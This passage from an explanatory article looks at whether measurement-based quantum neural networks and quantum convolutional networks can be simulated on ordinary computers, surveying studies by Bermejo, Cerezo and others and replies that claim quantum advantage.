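Some of these circuits are hard to simulate. In one version, training can turn off the measurements, so the design includes every circuit that its entangling gates could produce on their own. At random starting settings, however, an ordinary computer can usually estimate the circuit's average results efficiently. Training might move the circuit from these easy settings to hard ones, but Deshpande and colleagues leave open whether this happens in problems of practical interest. The same question applies to a MINN with general gates, since training may not reach the hard settings that exist.

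Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, give a general reason to expect the easy case. The quantities measurable on *n* qubits form a space whose size grows exponentially with *n*. A barren plateau arises when the circuit spreads the relevant information over this whole space. Designs that avoid the problem usually keep the information in a small part of the space, which an ordinary computer can simulate. Sometimes a quantum computer must first measure the input states, but the training requires no quantum circuit.

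They support this with many examples but no general proof, and they describe a contrived circuit that does not fit the pattern. Good starting settings might also lead to regions that are both trainable and hard to simulate. And a simulation whose computing requirements grow moderately with size can still be too slow in practice, so a smaller quantum advantage would remain possible.

### Quantum convolutional networks and the replies

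The strongest test of this reasoning so far concerns quantum convolutional networks, which share much with the MINN. They repeatedly apply two-qubit gates to neighbouring qubits and then remove half the qubits, until only a few are left. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 qubits to one. In one common version, the machine measures the qubits it removes and uses the results to control gates on their neighbours. The Maryland team also proposes this kind of partial measurement with feedback.

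Bermejo, Braccia and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable*, found that with random starting settings, the network's output depends mainly on quantities that involve only a few qubits of the input. If a simulation ignores quantities that involve more than *k* qubits, its average error shrinks as (2/3)ᵏ. This does not prove that the output still depends mainly on the few-qubit quantities during training, so they built a replacement that uses only those quantities and runs on an ordinary computer, and trained it on the tasks other researchers had used.

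In the largest test, the replacement had to distinguish two phases of a chain of 1,024 quantum spins. With 100 measurements of each state, it was more than 90% accurate on new states, and the simulation ran on a laptop. The whole experiment needed at most 20,000 measurements. Training a quantum network usually takes at least 5,000 measurements of each state at every step, which adds up to ten million for ten states and 200 steps.

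For MNIST, Bermejo and colleagues simulated eight qubits on two pairs of digits. Depending on how the image entered the circuit, the replacement classified 98% to 100% of images correctly for 0 and 1, and 87% to 99% for 0 and 9. These are the best of five runs on only 100 test images, so they are probably a little too high, but they are comparable to published results for the full quantum networks. No quantum computer was needed at any stage. Bermejo and colleagues call using these networks on classical data, such as photographs, "an ill-motivated task".

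They do not claim that every quantum convolutional network is simulable. They studied networks arranged in a line. Someone could also construct artificial tasks that defeat their method, for example by hiding a hard cryptographic problem in the data. They ask supporters to find a realistic task that a quantum network can learn and the ordinary replacement cannot.

Two replies from 2026 do not meet that challenge. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications*, a thesis on a different type of convolutional network, argues that its own tasks are harder because they have more than two classes. But the number of classes does not determine whether a few simple measurements are enough. Bermejo and colleagues also simulated 32-qubit networks on two tasks with four classes, with results similar to those of earlier quantum networks.

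*Beyond Barren Plateaus* (2026) reports a convolutional network with 98.7% accuracy and presents this as resolving the criticisms. High accuracy shows that the network can learn, which Bermejo and colleagues do not dispute. The network gets its starting settings from an ordinary computer and measures only a few qubits at a time, which both make it more likely that it can be simulated efficiently. It has yet to be tested on hardware. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), another thesis, accepts that ordinary computers can simulate several of these designs, but only under additional assumptions about their structure.

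This shows that partial measurement and entangling gates are not enough to rule out simulation. It doesn't prove that a general MINN can be simulated, because its layout and feedback are different. If the Maryland team runs a large MINN on digits, it will need to compare the result with both an ordinary neural network and a simplified simulation of the MINN.

### Hard to simulate is not the same as useful

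A circuit of random gates can produce results that no ordinary computer can reproduce in a reasonable time, but those results don't reveal which digit is in an image. A MINN could also be impossible to simulate and still offer no advantage at reading digits, because an ordinary network already recognises MNIST digits almost perfectly and is very easy to run.

*Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of models between those that an ordinary computer can fully simulate and those that remain "robustly quantum". An ordinary computer can't fully simulate these intermediate models, but it can handle the functions they learn. For example, if a re-uploading circuit's output is a sum of a manageable number of known waves, an ordinary program can fit the strength of each wave directly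 to the training data, without simulating the qubits.

Claims of advantage can also be much narrower than they sound. *Algorithmic Advantage on a Gate-Based Photonic Quantum Neural Network* (2026) describes a light-based network that learned "exclusive or" better than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. The paper calls this an algorithmic advantage rather than a full quantum advantage, because a slightly larger ordinary network solves the task easily.

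The Maryland team made more cautious claims in the published paper than in the preprint. In the preprint, they suggested that larger networks of this kind "could offer a route to near-term quantum advantage". In the published abstract, they mention only "a possible route toward classically nonsimulable architectures", a more modest goal that fits the evidence better. Lakhdar-Hamina remains hopeful about machine learning, and told UMD Physics that the experiment was a first step in a big project for many people.

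Other recent assessments are less optimistic. *From Promise to Practice* (2026), a review of the gap between quantum computing and its applications, places machine learning in an "even more uncertain position" than other uses. According to the review, researchers have clarified what an advantage would require, but whether any practical benefit will follow remains an open question. *Digital quantum simulation of many-body systems* (2025) reports growing evidence that narrows hopes for an advantage on classical data such as MNIST.

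Some researchers still see a role for quantum computers in processing classical data. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) claims an exponential advantage in its title, and *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) claims evidence of an advantage on machines of a size that already exists. An advantage for one algorithm does not carry over to another, so neither claim would settle the MINN's prospects.

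The case for quantum networks is stronger when the data are quantum from the start, as in the experiment that recognised topological order. Even then, the spin-chain results of Bermejo and colleagues show that simple measurements can be enough to classify the states. The MINN would have its best chance of outperforming ordinary computers on quantum states whose classes differ only in correlations among many qubits, and digit recognition cannot test whether it can tell such classes apart.
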